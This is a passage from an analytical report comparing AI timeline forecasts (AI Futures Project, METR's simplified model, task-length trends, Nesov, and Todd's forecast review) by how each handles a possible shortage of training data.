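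Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought the two most plausible limitations of current AI were difficulty learning from little data and difficulty learning continually on the job. He doubted that either would prevent AI research from accelerating, because developers could train on far more varied environments and learn from everything their deployed agents do. He added a year to the model's dates out of general caution.

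In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters moved their median dates for the Automated Coder earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in task length, new models and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-2026 the project had also begun to estimate the date from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Neither method includes a term for data, and Lifland still listed data bottlenecks among his reasons for expecting a later date than the model gave.

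### METR's eight-parameter model

METR (2026) published a simpler version of the AI Futures model in February, written by Thomas Kwa, with eight parameters instead of 33. Its two equations leave out data entirely:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, and with a higher β, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

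Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 and that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of research tasks. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of AI research by about mid-2032.

This model could represent a data shortage as slower growth in S. A rough calculation using the middle of each of Kwa's ranges gives a date of about the start of 2033. If data supplies two thirds of software progress, as it did in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, and this part stops in 2028, research becomes a third as productive and the date moves to about the middle of 2034. The delay is less than a year and a half because labour and compute keep growing and slower progress leaves easier improvements for later.

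If data instead makes each improvement harder to find than the last, β is the right parameter to change. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, and setting it to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Kwa needed both a high β and slow automation to push the median beyond 2036. He also considered the possibility that progress "hits a wall", which he described as slower growth in compute and labour around 2030, no new architectures, and laboratories finding nothing new to spend resources on. He did not mention data, although a shortage of text or tasks would be one reason for laboratories to find nothing.

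The treatment of S matters more than these calculations suggest. With the middle values, effective compute has to grow about 2-million-fold from January 2026 to reach 99% automation. In the worked example, pretraining on a fixed stock of text could gain at most 55-fold between Grok 4 and the cap, and the equivalent of another 51-fold after it. The total of about 2,800-fold would raise automation to only about 91%. Kwa's date therefore depends on software improvements that let a model learn more from the same text, or on methods such as reinforcement learning that need little new text. The measured 5-fold growth in efficiency doesn't separate these improvements from others.

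### What a trend line assumes about data

The simplest forecasts extend a line through past results without modeling inputs such as data. METR's original study of task length combined tests ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to problems that experts worked on for eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how combining these tests let METR draw a line through six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

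METR first estimated that task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. An updated set of tasks showed much faster growth in early 2026. On that basis, *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the update, put the median time to AGI at three years. That spring, Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar forecast in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He expected something like AGI in three to four years if trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated. He considered benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute, but not data. Epoch AI also left data out of the curves it fitted to test for an acceleration, which depend only on the date.

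A trend line through past scores includes the effect of everything that changed over the same period, including the growth in training data. The open copy of GPT-2's training set contains about 9 billion tokens, and Qwen3 used 4,000 times as many in 2025, or 36 trillion. If task length had depended on that growth, another six years on the same line would require 144 quadrillion tokens, which is 480 times Epoch AI's estimate of usable human text. Anyone who extends the line that far is assuming that developers have a substitute for human text.

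There is good evidence that AI developers had a substitute for more human text by 2025. The largest published training sets stopped growing that spring, and the length of tasks that models can complete has since grown faster than before. But a trend that depends on reinforcement learning and better use of existing text can slow for different reasons, such as a shortage of good tasks, than one that depends on more text. The long record therefore supports extrapolation less than it seems to, because only the last year or two reflects the current mix of inputs.

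The effect on the date depends on how much of the trend came from better data. The table starts from METR's November 2026 estimate of up to 27 hours. The middle row removes the 1.5-fold annual gain in effective compute that came from data in Patel and Han's experiments, so every doubling takes 23% longer. The bottom row returns to METR's original trend.

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
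|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.4 months | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |

Losing the data gains delays the longer milestone by about five months, while a return to the old trend delays it by 21 months. The choice of which years to fit therefore affects the forecast more than the data adjustment does, unless the shortage also reduces what developers gain from compute.

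The choice of milestone adds another uncertainty. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based his forecast partly on tasks that take a month, but required AI to complete them 80% of the time instead of half. He thought AI was unlikely to reach this milestone by the start of 2028, and even less likely to have fully automated AI research by then. Most of the paths he could see to such an early date involved a large breakthrough that broke the trend.

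### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI infrastructure on the forum LessWrong, is unusual in considering data and money together in a forecast. In 2025 he argued that training compute would keep growing at its recent pace until about 2027, because AI companies were already building one-gigawatt data centres. Keeping that pace would then require five-gigawatt campuses by 2028, but he saw too few firm plans for these and expected them between 2029 and 2031. Even a single campus would strain the largest companies, since it would cost roughly $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

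Nesov expected natural text to run out at about the same time. He also pointed out that mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter, which brings the limit closer. If reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities that pretraining had already created, developers would lose growth in both compute and text at once, and the remaining progress might take decades instead of years.

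The two limits overlap, however, because slower growth in compute also postpones the shortage of text. In the worked example, reducing annual growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold moves the shortage from early 2028 to late 2029. The joint argument is strongest if Nesov is right about reinforcement learning, but the gains of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against his view. His forecast of slower growth in compute cannot be tested until the end of the decade.

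The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats data similarly but doesn't choose an outcome. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy. It also says progress could equally, in principle, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. This describes the disagreement fairly, but a policymaker can't work out from it how likely a data bottleneck is or how many years it would add to a timeline.

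The next table compares the forecasts. The dates in the second column are for different milestones, so they show how each forecast responds to data but not which forecaster is more optimistic.

| Forecast | Central date | Role of data | Effect of a worse supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI in 2050 | Sets the compute needed | None, since supply has no limit |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI in 2040 | Part of software efficiency | About a year if AGI takes ten times the compute |
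| Epoch AI, 2024 | No date for AGI | One of four limits on compute | Smaller runs in 2030 if supply is below 800 trillion tokens |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence by early 2028 | The scenario assumes that synthetic data works | Cannot be calculated |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | Proportional to algorithmic progress | Up to 18 months, already in the date |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated in mid-2032 | None | Just under a year and a half in the rough calculation |
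| Task-length trend, late 2026 | Tasks of a working year in late 2028 | Implicit in the trend | About five months if gains from data end |

### Could automated researchers solve the data problem?

In most of these models, progress accelerates once AI can do AI research, so the years before that point matter far more than the years after. A data shortage before then delays everything that follows, but a later one may occur when much more research effort is available to address it.

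Greenblatt has suggested that automated research would be well suited to improving training data. As Patel and Han report, he noted that many past improvements look like something automated researchers could find by experiment. A researcher changes a filter or a rewriting prompt, trains a model on the resulting data and checks whether it scores better. Each test has a clear outcome, and AI agents can run thousands of them. Patel and Han accept that progress in data might therefore speed up a great deal once AI does the research.

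The compute needed for experiments limits how far automated research on data can go. One percent of the compute used to train Grok 4 is enough for about 5,000 test runs of 10^21 FLOP, but only five of 10^24. Small tests can also mislead, since Mohri and colleagues found that strict filtering helps small models and harms larger ones. An automated researcher would have to guess which results will hold at full scale, as people do now, or wait for more compute.

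Some data also can't come from experiments on existing text. A laboratory that needs recordings of chip engineers at work, or the results of a year-long clinical trial, has to wait for them however many AI researchers it employs. Forethought estimates that such work might make each step of an intelligence explosion take 50% longer, but progress would still accelerate. In the kind of model Kwa uses, the effect could be even smaller. Suppose that gathering data from people makes up 5% of AI research and AI can never do it. With the middle values of his ranges, research at 95% automation would go about 30% slower than at 99%. The slowdown isn't larger because even unlimited labour would need compute for its experiments.

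That estimate treats human data as an ordinary research task, which a laboratory can do a little less of and still make progress. If models cannot learn an important skill without human data, the remaining 5% stops progress in that skill. AI research is probably less exposed to this problem than medicine or management, because most of its results come from computers. The feedback between AI and AI research could therefore start before developers have solved the data problem in other fields, and could then help to solve it.

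METR looked for such a feedback loop at Anthropic, a leading laboratory. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that the use of AI explained about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If most of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning instead, as nostalgebraist suggests, there is less room for a feedback loop.

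METR, whose staff had seen Anthropic's internal figures on data efficiency, found no sign of a data bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But the staff's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detail, and Mowshowitz quotes their conclusion that they are "not confident in our current assessment". Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts. Twelve months is also short compared with most timelines, and even the central estimate in the worked example has text running out later than that.

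### Did forecasters who worried about bottlenecks do worse?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that events they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

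Todd forecast in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for agents would all keep working until 2028. So far they have, but his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

Todd's comparison can't show whether people who stressed bottlenecks did worse, because it groups forecasters by occupation and not by their reasons. Superforecasters may have predicted slower progress because they start from how rarely dramatic change happens, not because of any view on data. Company leaders had seen unpublished results, and they also had an interest in sounding optimistic.

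People who took the reported slowdown in pretraining in late 2024 as a sign that AI was stalling were proved wrong within months. But AI 2027, which assumed that synthetic data would work, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. They expected slower growth in compute and labour to slow progress later, and did not list data as a cause.

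Lifland's forecasts are the closest thing to a test of whether allowing for data bottlenecks makes a difference, since he explicitly did so. In an earlier forecast, he had allowed for unknown problems by choosing 2030 for a coding milestone that a model put at December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. After December 2025, however, progress was faster than he expected, and he brought his date forward by well over a year. Kokotajlo, who had made no separate allowance for data, moved his by a similar amount. Two forecasters who share a model and most of their evidence are too few to show that the allowance made any difference.

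Scoring forecasts against benchmarks also favours those that predict fast progress, because benchmarks contain many tasks with checkable answers, on which reinforcement learning works best. According to Naam, AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for vague instructions and faulty tools, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of that size. If a shortage of good training data mainly holds back work that programs can't check, benchmark scores will not show it.

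The period Todd studied is also too early to test how well forecasters treated data. In the worked example, developers don't run out of text until early 2028, and the delay is slight at first. A forecaster who was right about data should therefore have made nearly the same predictions for the end of 2026 as one who ignored it. Their forecasts diverge for 2029 and later, if compute has kept growing fast enough for the supply of text to matter.
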